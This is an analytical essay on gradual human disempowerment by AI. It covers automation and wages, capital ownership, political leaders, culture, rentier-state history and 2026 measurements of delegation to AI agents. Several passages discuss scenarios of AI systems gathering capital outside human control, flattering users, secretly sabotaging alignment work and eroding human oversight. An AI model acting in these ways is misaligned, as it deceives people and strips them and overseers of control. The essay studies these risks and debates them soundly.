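Once *Φ* passes this threshold, some workers have to move to tasks that machines can also do, and from then on a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Wages rise until machines can perform roughly 80% of tasks. They start to fall sharply at about 83% and lose around 85% of their value, although there are still 9% of tasks that only people can do when the fall ends.

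Investment has the opposite effect. Adding machines increases *K*, which raises the threshold and can make labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, and Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | They rise indefinitely |
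| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The figures of 20 and 5 years come from a range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023, not from the model. The model's main lesson is that the speed of automation matters. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that wages may fall even if full automation never arrives, if automation proceeds too quickly. Wages can also keep growing after machines can do everything, if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest.

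In the 20-year scenario, the economy grows by 18% a year after wages have collapsed. The model has a single household that represents everyone. It supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so it becomes extremely rich. Korinek and Suh explain how wages could stop mattering, but people cannot lose control of the economy in their model because they assume that people own all of it.

### Whether owners would stay in charge

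Davidson thinks people would continue to own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, and they can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, he expects competition to push those wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, because companies can quickly build more computing power. The systems would then have nothing left to save. A state could also tax their income at more than 50% and give the money to people. He accepts that only a small fraction of people would own much capital.

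Kulveit replied that shares and taxes are worth something only if the state is willing to enforce them, so more would depend on the state. Davidson asked how this would differ from today, when property already depends on the state. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This gives ordinary people good reason to worry, but it gives less reason to think that the people who control the state would lose their own property.

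Duvenaud also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest at the time in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, three leading AI developers. Another commenter objected that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people. Davidson concluded that the rules favour the humans who are allowed to invest, and so again lead to power concentration.

Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, gives a historical reason to doubt that owners of capital stay in charge. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocracies owned nearly all the capital in most societies and also controlled politics. Industry needed enormous investment, so they should have been ideally placed to dominate it. Within one or two centuries they had become marginal or irrelevant, and in many countries this happened without violence.

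Millidge thinks the aristocrats fell behind partly because the valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and most of the growth went to new firms that the existing rich did not own. Investors today have the same problem, because a fund that tracks the stock market holds established companies and misses most start-ups. Landlords also could no longer claim most of what their tenants produced. A landlord who knew how much wheat a field would yield could set a rent that took nearly all of the farmer's surplus, but he did not know how much a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept what was left after rent. Shareholders similarly know less than managers about what a company is doing, and Millidge expects this gap to widen when AI systems manage companies. In his account, humans could become richer than ever while their share of the economy shrinks towards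 zero.

Several readers disputed the history. One remarked that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich. Others replied that this overlooks the many noble families who lost their land to revolution, reform or conquest.

A stronger objection is that the aristocrats did not own the industrialists, who were free to get rich for themselves. One reader argued that with strongly aligned AI, aristocrats who held a given share of the capital would also have had the same share of industrialists and workers, all devoted to enriching them. A landlord's ignorance of factories would not have mattered, because his own industrialist would have understood them. The comparison is therefore weakest when AI systems do as they are told. Millidge assumes AI agents that build up their own capital, but he concedes that there is little direct economic incentive to create them instead of systems that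 follow human wishes.

### How quickly a share can shrink

A small amount of capital outside human control could matter if it grew fast enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world starts with 100 units of capital. People direct 99 of them, and nobody effectively directs the other one. Human-directed capital grows by 5% a year and the other capital by 20%.

| Year | Human-directed capital | Other capital | Human share | Human share if the other capital grows by only 8% |
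|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 18 | 238 | 27 | 90% | 98% |
| 34 | 520 | 492 | 51% | 97% |
| 50 | 1,135 | 9,100 | 11% | 96% |

The human share falls to 90% after about 18 years and to 50% after about 34. Human wealth still rises every year and has grown more than fivefold by year 34, so this is relative disempowerment. If the other capital grows by 8% a year instead of 20%, the human share takes about 163 years to fall to 50%. If it grows by 5%, the human share stays at 99%.

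*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that if everyone has about equally good AI systems to advise them on investments, everyone will earn the same rate of return and keep the same share of total wealth. The argument was originally a warning about permanent inequality between people, but the same reasoning implies that humans as a group would also keep their share.

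Millidge argues that humans must capture all the value in a growing economy to keep their share, since even a 1% leak to AI systems repeats in every round of growth. He is right that the human share would shrink, but a leak that small would take a very long time to matter. If the economy grew by 20% a year and 1% of the new wealth from human-owned capital went to AI systems that kept it, the human share would take about 415 years to halve. But Millidge thinks established owners usually keep less than half of new value, and if half of it leaked, the share would halve in about eight years.

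Even if AI systems obey their owners, capital outside human control might grow much faster, year after year, than capital that people supervise, because people are slow. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects owners who insist on making decisions to lose to owners who give an AI system a goal and let it gather resources on its own. He reads the economist Tyler Cowen as assuming that people will own and therefore control every AI system, and replies that many people will choose to make theirs autonomous.

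Davidson has a good answer to this. He could let his AI systems make as much money as possible for him without oversight, and the money would still be his. An owner can therefore move fast without giving up the proceeds, but he has to be right to trust the system, since he will not be checking it.

One defender of the paper imagined two rival teams. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must remain in charge. The defender predicted that Team A would survive but its people would no longer be in power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Team B's AI could compete in the same way while letting its people decide how to use what it gained. Team B might need a month to make its AI trustworthy, but it would have to do this only once.

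Much depends on whether Greenblatt is right that the cost comes only once. If people in the illustration lost half their capital in year 0 and both kinds of capital then grew at the same rate, the human share would drop from 99% to 98% and stay there. If their capital instead grew 15 percentage points a year more slowly than the other kind, their share would fall to 11% in fifty years. David Krueger, another of Kulveit's co-authors, expects a lasting gap. He thinks making AI systems safe will severely reduce their performance, so competition will stop people from using safe systems even if they know how to build them.

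However well the AI works, people's capital could also fall behind because they spend part of what it earns. If all capital earns 20% a year but people spend three quarters of their earnings, their capital grows by only 5%, while capital that supports nobody can reinvest everything. Very rich people would not need to spend such a large share, and if they spent 3 of the 20 percentage points, the other capital would take about 180 years to catch up with theirs.

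The human share could fall even with no difference in growth. If people lost effective control of 2% of their capital each year, perhaps because AI managers ran companies that shareholders no longer understood, their share would fall to 50% in about 34 years, as in the table. They would still legally own this capital, so ordinary wealth statistics would not show the change.

If a state taxed the income of the fast-growing capital at 50% and gave the money to people who reinvested it, the human share would never fall below two thirds. This supports Davidson's confidence in taxation, but the state would have to keep collecting the tax and passing it on.

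### Whether leaders would stay in charge

Davidson doubts that the people who run states and AI companies, including Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, would let themselves be pushed aside. A few countries and a few companies lead in AI, so only dozens of people would have to cooperate to prevent this. They deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of what was coming. Greenblatt thinks they would not even need to cooperate. Each could ask an AI what a new arrangement would lead to, and reject it out of self-interest if the AI predicted that they would lose control.

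Kulveit thinks this misdescribes how large organisations work. The person at the top often serves the organisation more than he directs it, much as the British state acts in the name of a king who has little say. Kulveit expects governments to align AI with their institutions rather than with officeholders. If the US government's AI serves the government in general, officials may end up approving whatever it decides. An AI that served the president personally would mean the republic had become a dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

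Davidson asked why officials would not see this coming and change the system's goals, and why an AI aligned with the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's dilemma also omits the possibility of an AI system that follows the law. Such a system could deny full control to any one person, as a constitutional government already does. People would keep collective control as long as a legislature could change the law and the system obeyed the new one. Kulveit needs to explain why legislatures would lose that ability, for example by coming to depend on systems that nobody understands well enough to change.

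Krueger suggested that some leaders might give up control knowingly. A ruler could accept a bargain in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI then does as it pleases. Rivals would have to accept similar bargains to keep up, even if they cared about the more distant future. Leaders who wanted to stop would have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating, and they might not find a division that all of them consider fair. This could happen even if AI systems do as they are told, but only if some leaders care more about winning now than about holding power over the long term.

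Good advice may not help leaders who do not want it. Duvenaud pointed out that political leaders regularly choose bad advisers, citing examples collected by the researcher Steve Byrnes. One was Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, who imposed price controls even though he could have consulted the best economists in the world about them. Such examples show that leaders can damage their countries even when good advice is available, but they are weaker evidence that leaders would ignore a warning about losing their own power.

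Another sceptic, commenting on the original paper, argued that owners and politicians would stay in charge if three conditions held: people can prevent AI systems from telling them serious lies, no powerful society gives AI systems strong property rights before it has good reason to trust them, and countries avoid a war so desperate that they gamble with humanity's survival. The sceptic conceded that any of these conditions would be hard to restore once lost. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the property rights condition was likely to fail first.

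The sceptic also asked for a concrete story: if people were starving while the state built gold statues of AI gods, what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to end it? Kulveit and colleagues have a better answer for milder losses, because voters would have less to complain about.

### Whether people would still want control

What voters want might also change. Davidson agrees that AI systems will probably produce most culture, but expects humans to keep control as customers because they will have the money. He also expects that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy the people who are flourishing.

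Kulveit objected that this treats customers' tastes as given, though AI systems that produce most culture would help shape those tastes. His example was anonymous social media accounts that people in India and Pakistan run for money. These accounts often influence right-wing discussion in the United States and, he says, the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them.

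Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that make culture. Duvenaud answered that humans already own businesses that produce clickbait, and they produce it because it is profitable. Ownership would give people little control over culture if every owner who made something better lost out to competitors.

A commenter in the same thread argued more hopefully that groups who favour human control could compete for attention even if they funded only 1% of the AI systems that produce content. This assumes that a small budget is enough to make material about as engaging as anything else, in which case those groups would win if people liked their message more. The argument is plausible if extra spending soon stops making content more persuasive. It is less reassuring if a few companies decide what each person sees.

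Krueger worried most about the spread of the belief that people should hand power to AI as quickly as possible. Davidson accepted that ordinary economic competition could spread this belief even while people remained rich. This weakens his earlier claim that economic power would protect people's cultural power. He still denied that acting on the belief would be a disaster if the AI systems were sufficiently aligned.

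### Whether middling alignment could last

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinct from other AI dangers if AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. He doubts that such systems would stay misaligned, because people could use them to improve alignment. Shulman made a similar objection to Christiano's slow scenario. Millions of superintelligent systems, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a human, could work on alignment for years. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI. Systems that aimed only for a good score might neither solve the problem nor sabotage the work, but he expects people would probably notice, since such systems would not try to hide the problem. For similar reasons, he would leave most work on gradual disempowerment until it begins to show.

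However, finding a solution may not be enough. An obedient AI system might truthfully tell its owner that it could build a more powerful successor with a 90% chance of being aligned, and that the owner would fall behind without one. An owner in a close race might accept. If he accepted seven such offers, and the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be below 50%.

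Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms tailoring their systems to customers. In this scenario, people come to prefer AI that flatters them and justifies what they are doing. To compete, people have to use systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create to their own purposes. A minority sees what is happening, but everyone else takes its warnings as an attack.

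Davidson then changed the story so that developers had solved alignment. Companies could sell truthful AI but choose not to, because it says awkward things about them, and they deceive themselves about this too. Eventually nobody has an adviser that will warn of disaster. He found this version more convincing than he had expected, but still not a major threat, because customers will insist on truthful AI wherever they can check its answers, and that honesty may carry over to questions they cannot check. Employees of the AI companies would also want truthful systems for themselves.

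The story would be less likely if people could buy AI from suppliers that did not share the big developers' interests. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes that governments require developers to give third parties deep access to their models. Competing firms could then align the models with the interests of different users, without the security risks of releasing them to everyone. People who wanted a truthful adviser could get one more easily, but people who preferred flattery could also buy an AI that flattered them.

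### Whether delegation is bad at all

Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to AI could be good. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might do better in all three respects. Delegation could even increase people's effective control over events, because more of what they wanted would happen. He thinks refusing to delegate could be a grave mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

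Similarly, a patient gives a surgeon control of an operation because she wants to get well, and she would be less likely to recover if she directed each cut. But she chose the surgeon, and she can refuse the next operation. Kulveit's question about whom the AI serves therefore matters here too, because an AI system that a government or company has aligned with its own interests might be extremely competent and still give citizens less of what they want.

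Davidson and his critics could both accept a good deal of delegation to AI if people can revoke it. They would disagree most about a permanent handover to AI that people had strong reasons to trust. People might be far better off than under their own rule if that trust was justified, but they would have to judge systems much more capable than themselves and could not undo the handover if they judged wrongly. Mowshowitz would consider asking a trustworthy AI how people could keep control, but he worries that they may have taken irreversible steps by then.

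One reader of Millidge's essay went further and argued that peaceful disempowerment need not be bad. Many aristocrats gained individually from industrialisation, and some came to care more about other people's welfare than about their class's dominance. Humans could likewise come to regard advanced AI systems as people who deserve a share of the future. Another reader asked whether someone with this view would also hand over all his belongings, and pointed out that the new rulers might not care about humans in return. The aristocrats who lost their position could still work, vote and go to court in a society that other humans ran, but people who had permanently handed over power to AI would have to rely on its goodwill for all of these.

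## What history shows about power lost slowly

Some governments have needed their citizens much less than others have, and their record is a partial test of whether rulers look after people they do not need.

### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies to rentier states, whose governments get much of their income from selling oil or other resources abroad. A rentier government can keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money. It can also use the money to buy loyalty or pay for police.

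Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a share of its economy. He allowed for average income, the size of the Muslim population, membership of the OECD (then mostly a club of rich industrial countries), and how democratic the state had been five years earlier. An increase in oil reliance of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely countries differ) went with a loss of 0.49 points over five years. States as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45% of the economy, lost 1.5 points.

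Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. Farming employs many people and brings the state little direct income, while oil employs few people and brings in a lot. We would expect this difference if governments listen to the people they need.

The predicted harm was much smaller in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people, the predicted loss from a new oil field worth $10 billion a year was 0.93 points if average income was $800, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. This is mainly because the same field makes up a far larger share of a poor country's economy, so the figures aren't evidence that rich countries resist the effects of oil any better.

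Oil-rich countries also differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with its own past. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, studied change within countries using records going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and in many of their tests they became more democratic.

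Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then took over the industry and, by one estimate, raised their share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil harms democracy by giving governments money they don't have to raise from citizens, the harm should appear only after these takeovers. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries moved to democracy at almost the same rate, but after 1980 the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers.

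Andersen and Ross found a modest effect. They estimated that an extra $2,600 or so of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 when they dated the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points when they dated it to 1984, so the estimate is not very precise. Among oil producers after 1984, oil explained about 3% of the variation in democracy scores. They think the true effect on dictatorships is larger, because their figures average over dictatorships and democracies, and oil seems to help dictators survive without doing much to existing democracies.

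Other researchers doubt that oil has a general effect on democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect, even after 1980. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that oil money arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democracies despite being major oil producers. They trace the apparent worldwide pattern to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa. But Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a nontrivial negative link between oil and democracy that varied with a country's region and institutions.

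Better evidence comes from countries whose oil was running out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries where production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved with the group's average trend. Fifteen years after it, the scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 relative to that trend. The rise was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980 and about 20 for the larger producers among them, though there were only six. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak. Over the next six or seven years, protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive, while state violence did not increase.

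These governments seem to have become more responsive once they needed their citizens again, which supports the claim about implicit control. The result also shows that people can recover lost influence, but they did so because the oil ran down, and income from AI might not.

Oil money can also keep politicians in office while they still depend on voters. In Brazil, a fixed formula gives some towns a share of the royalties from offshore oil, and local politicians cannot influence the amount. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, compared about 950 municipalities and found that royalties helped incumbents win re-election, particularly where the institutions meant to check them were weak. Incumbents in those places hired more public employees and spent more on administration and campaigns, and more people voted. They used the money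 to win votes, which they would not have needed to do if votes no longer counted. Dictators benefit too. A large oil or gas discovery cuts an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30–50%, according to *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators* (2024).

For today's democracies, the most relevant cases are countries that were already democratic when they found oil. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that had oil shocks with weighted averages of similar countries that did not. In most cases oil reduced democracy in the long run, but it did no harm where democracy was already strong. Similarly, Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that an enormous oil discovery has not transformed politics in Guyana.

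This supports the view that elections and laws can keep working even when a government has another source of money. But Norway is an easy test of that view, because its fuel exports were only about 13% of its economy in 1995, by Ross's figures. Its government still relied on people to produce most of the country's income and pay taxes on it.

The Gulf monarchies fit the argument less well. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but have almost no political rights. Citizens, whose labour the state needs much less, receive generous public services and well-paid government jobs. The rulers may want the loyalty of a small citizenry for other reasons, but the example shows that a state can deny rights to people whose work it needs and treat people well without needing their work. The citizens' position resembles relative disempowerment, since they are prosperous but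 have little power to change their government.

### Soldiers, taxpayers and voters

Kulveit and colleagues also rely on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive because they needed taxes and soldiers from their people. They add that autocracies in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both into democracies after two generations.

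The evidence that taxation leads to demands for representation is mixed. Historians have traced such demands in early modern England and France to rulers' attempts to raise taxes. Ross cites a study of Jordan, where pressure for representation grew after foreign aid and money from workers abroad fell in the 1980s. But he also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little sign that taxation had led to demands for accountable or democratic government in the Middle East, though harsh taxes had provoked revolts, especially in the countryside.

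Military need has a similarly loose connection to the vote. Britain extended the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, while a conscript army was fighting in France. The same law gave it to most women over 30, whom the state had not conscripted, but left out younger women, who had done much of the work in munitions factories. The war may help explain the reform's timing, but military need alone does not explain who gained the vote.

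The Soviet Union depended on the labour of almost everyone and kept a mass army, yet it never allowed its citizens to vote the ruling party out. Because it needed people, it had reason to educate them and keep most of them healthy, which is weaker protection than a vote. David Duvenaud similarly says that even terrible governments have mostly avoided starving or killing a large share of their citizens, because they needed them. This protection can still fail, as it did in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, which killed millions of people, many of them farmers whose grain the state wanted.

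If being needed has never guaranteed people political rights, no longer being needed might matter less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. But people could still have to be needed to keep their rights, even if being needed is not enough to win them.

### How the British crown lost its power

In his exchange with Davidson, Kulveit gave the British monarchy as an example of power that now exists only formally. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in what these bodies collected and could spend the proceeds. Today's king has neither power, although the money is still collected in his name. Kulveit thinks future institutions could likewise collect income in the name of people who have little say over it.

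A critic replied that the monarchs noticed they were losing this power, and some fought to keep it. Charles I defied Parliament, lost a civil war and was executed. His son regained the throne on stricter terms. James II challenged Parliament again and lost the throne to a successor who accepted much narrower powers. Later British monarchs peacefully gave up most of their remaining power, but by then they had seen Louis XVI of France executed. In the critic's view, the equivalent with AI would be violent takeovers in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in others, which is closer to the usual AI takeover scenario.

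Both readings fit part of the history. Parliament had won the main confrontations by 1689, but the crown lost much of its everyday influence afterwards, without a war at home. No monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708, though the legal power to do so still exists. Kulveit's reading therefore supports the claim that an office can outlast its power. It gives little support to the idea that people who are losing power will fail to notice, since Charles I noticed and fought, though unsuccessfully.

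The struggle also illustrates implicit control. Charles I ruled without Parliament for eleven years, then recalled it in 1640 because he needed money for a war against the Scots. Parliament could make demands because he could not pay for an army without it. A king with a large independent income, such as oil revenue, might never have recalled Parliament.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that kings lost power partly because they lost their purpose. Medieval lords accepted a king because his court let them settle disputes without fighting one another. This reason weakened once kings began to gather real power. The participant also thought that persuasion played a part. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions, because no writer who flattered the aristocracy was nearly as witty. If every side had AI writers, people in power would no longer have to tolerate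 hostile writers like Voltaire for their wit.

Kings, like the landed aristocrats in Millidge's account, lost power to other people, and many of their subjects gained a say in government as a result. Their decline therefore shows how one group of humans can displace another, but not how humanity as a whole could lose control.

### Resistance and the expectation of AI

Jedlička argues that the one-way feedback loops described by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh leave out struggles like these. He thinks the future is more likely to branch, and describes several mechanisms that could change its course.

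People respond to what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. Depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers might turn against AI after layoffs even if bad management caused them.

Shared beliefs can then become organised movements. Jedlička expects a conflict over the AI industry in which "AI loyalists" would face an organised resistance. The conflict may go further in some countries than in others. He thinks the European Union's worker protections could soften the shock of lost jobs, while China's government could restrict both the use of AI and public debate about it.

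Early decisions can also be hard to reverse. An 1846 British law settled a dispute over railway track width, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty others. Comparable choices in AI include whether developers release their models for anyone to run and which rules they build into them.

Finally, people may form strong feelings about AI itself. Jedlička cites a 2026 study in which children bonded within days with robots that offered touch and warmth but could not speak. Some people who grow up with such companions may defend AI in politics. Others may feel that an AI carer restricts their freedom and rebel against it, a response psychologists call reactance.

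Some of these mechanisms would make gradual disempowerment more likely. If early decisions are hard to reverse, a society may be unable to undo a bad arrangement, and people who love their AI companions may not want to undo it. So Jedlička's list is a stronger argument against a smooth and predictable decline than against a permanent one.

He also proposes the idea of a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a threshold in AI development, such as runaway growth in machine intelligence, after which society changes profoundly. A social singularity is a break in society that happens because people expect this threshold, possibly before any such AI exists. The response must be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest does not qualify. For example, voters who expected AI to take over might elect a government that shut down the largest data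 centres, and their expectation would then have helped to prevent the takeover.

Jedlička accepts that the authorities might suppress such a revolt and entrench the existing order for decades or permanently. He gives no probability for a social singularity and does not say what conditions would produce one, so the idea is difficult to test. He also allows that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest erupts. The unrest would show that people had recognized what was happening, but it might come after the point of no return.

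The Luddites, textile workers who smashed looms in 1811 and 1812, saw early that machines threatened their trades. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. The revolt did not stop the machines, because employers could find other workers to run them and the soldiers followed orders.

Hollywood's screenwriters did better in 2023. After a strike of nearly five months, their union won a contract that barred studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. Studios also had to tell writers if any material they were given to work from was AI-generated. The contract did not ban studios from using AI, and it ran only until May 2026.

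The strike worked because studios needed scripts and had no good substitute for screenwriters. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this leverage. A similar strike would achieve much less once studios could get equally good scripts from AI. Workers who want lasting protection would have to win it while employers still need them, then find another way to defend it when the contract comes up for renewal.

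### The missing precedent

In all these cases, somebody still needed human labour. Qatar needs its foreign workers, and the mill owners who defeated the Luddites needed people to tend the new machines. Displaced workers could move to other jobs, and their descendants later gained the vote in a country that still depended on them.

Human labour as a whole has never become unnecessary, and the research on oil cannot be extrapolated to show what would happen if it did. Taken at face value, Ross's estimate implies that a country whose fuel exports equalled its entire economy would lose about 3.5 points out of 10 on his democracy scale. But no country in his data came close to that level, and even such a country would have needed people as soldiers, police and officials.

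History gives good reason to expect resistance, but kings and weavers could more easily recognise what was happening to them because each lost something specific to an opponent they could identify. A population whose income was rising while its influence shrank might find it harder to decide whom to fight, or whether it had anything to fight about.

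## What the use of AI so far shows about delegation

No past society has stopped needing people, so the next best evidence is what people are handing over to AI now. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to track this. In the economy, they would measure AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track what proportion of major corporate decisions AI systems mainly make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would measure how much widely consumed material still comes from people, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI have become. In politics, they would track the complexity of laws, as a rough guide to whether citizens can follow them. They would also track AI's role in courts, policy-making and security forces, and whether democratic methods still change what governments do.

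Statistics offices, companies and researchers cover only part of this list.

| Indicator | Does anyone measure it now? |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Yes, statistics offices publish it regularly |
| AI's share of output | No official series separates it from income on other capital |
| Corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | Not in general, though some AI developers publish figures about their own work |
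| Unsupervised spending by AI systems | No regular figures |
| AI's share of what people read, watch and hear | Partly; it is easier to count what people publish than what others consume |
| Relationships between people and AI | Partly; AI companies study conversations on their own products |
| Complexity of laws | Occasionally; researchers count words and cross-references |
| AI's role in law, policy and security | Mostly scattered news reports |
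| Effect of voting on policy | Occasionally; political scientists compare policies with opinion polls |

Most existing figures count the tasks AI performs, but people can delegate many tasks and keep firm control. A newspaper that has AI write all its weather reports can go back to a human writer next week. A hospital might use AI for only one task in a hundred, but if that task is allotting emergency beds and nobody on the staff can still do it, the hospital has lost control of something important. Evidence of lost control would have to show that people can no longer overrule the AI, no longer know when they should, or could not take the work back without losses they would refuse to accept. Kulveit and colleagues say it is still an open research question how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

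### How much work people hand over

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used it at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it every day. These surveys show how widely AI is used, but they tell us very little about how much people delegate to it. A café that asks a chatbot to improve its menu and a lender that lets AI approve loans both count as using AI.

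For its Economic Index, Anthropic analyses what people ask its AI model, Claude, to do. It divides conversations into automation, in which a user hands over a task with little further input, and augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on it together. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of business uses through its programming interface as automation, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, its chat service. The share of chats in which people handed over a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%.

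The rise did not continue. By November 2025, augmentation was ahead on Claude.ai by 52% to 45%, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Anthropic (2026) found in its March report that augmentation had increased slightly again, both in chats and through the programming interface. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts the February figure for chats at 53%. It also notes that automation through the programming interface fell sharply, but attributes this to a shift in how workflows are classified, so the fall may be poor evidence of what businesses were doing.

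Much of the work people delegate to AI has moved from chats to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little help, so someone who looked only at chats might wrongly conclude that people had stopped delegating more. On GitHub, a site where programmers keep code, the share of projects that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

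In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chats and Cowork, another Anthropic product. About two thirds of this gap arose because people delegated more within the same kinds of task, and the rest because they used Claude Code for different tasks. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

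Delegation can therefore rise a lot even if the share of chats that people automate stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people automate half of their chat sessions and 80% of their agent sessions. If agents grow from 10% to 60% of all sessions, the automated share rises from 53% to 68%, even though nobody has changed how they use either product.

People don't necessarily do less work when AI does more. In conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn as in those from the worst-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic thinks this looks more like AI assisting workers than replacing them. The comparison covers only chat and Cowork, where people are most likely to stay involved.

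### Delegation inside the AI companies

AI developers have gone furthest in delegating their own work to AI, and they have begun to publish figures on it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude already led about a quarter of the company's research and development.

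According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of it from general instructions while people only supervised. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work but did none of it with full autonomy. To measure this, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation.

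According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported a different measure in October 2026, the share of code changes that still needed a person to steer or contribute. That share was about 88%, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. The amount of code AI writes can therefore be a misleading measure of how much people have delegated to it.

Even so, "steering" can mean anything from designing a change to glancing at it before clicking a button. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. To cope, employees have built tools that summarise what the agents are doing, so they increasingly supervise through other software.

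Human attention has become the main constraint on how fast AI agents work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic occur because an agent is waiting for a human. This supports both sides of the argument about delegation. Agents that wait are still under someone's authority, but every wait gives the company a reason to let them proceed alone, and a rival that did so would avoid most of the delays. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to weaken supervision.

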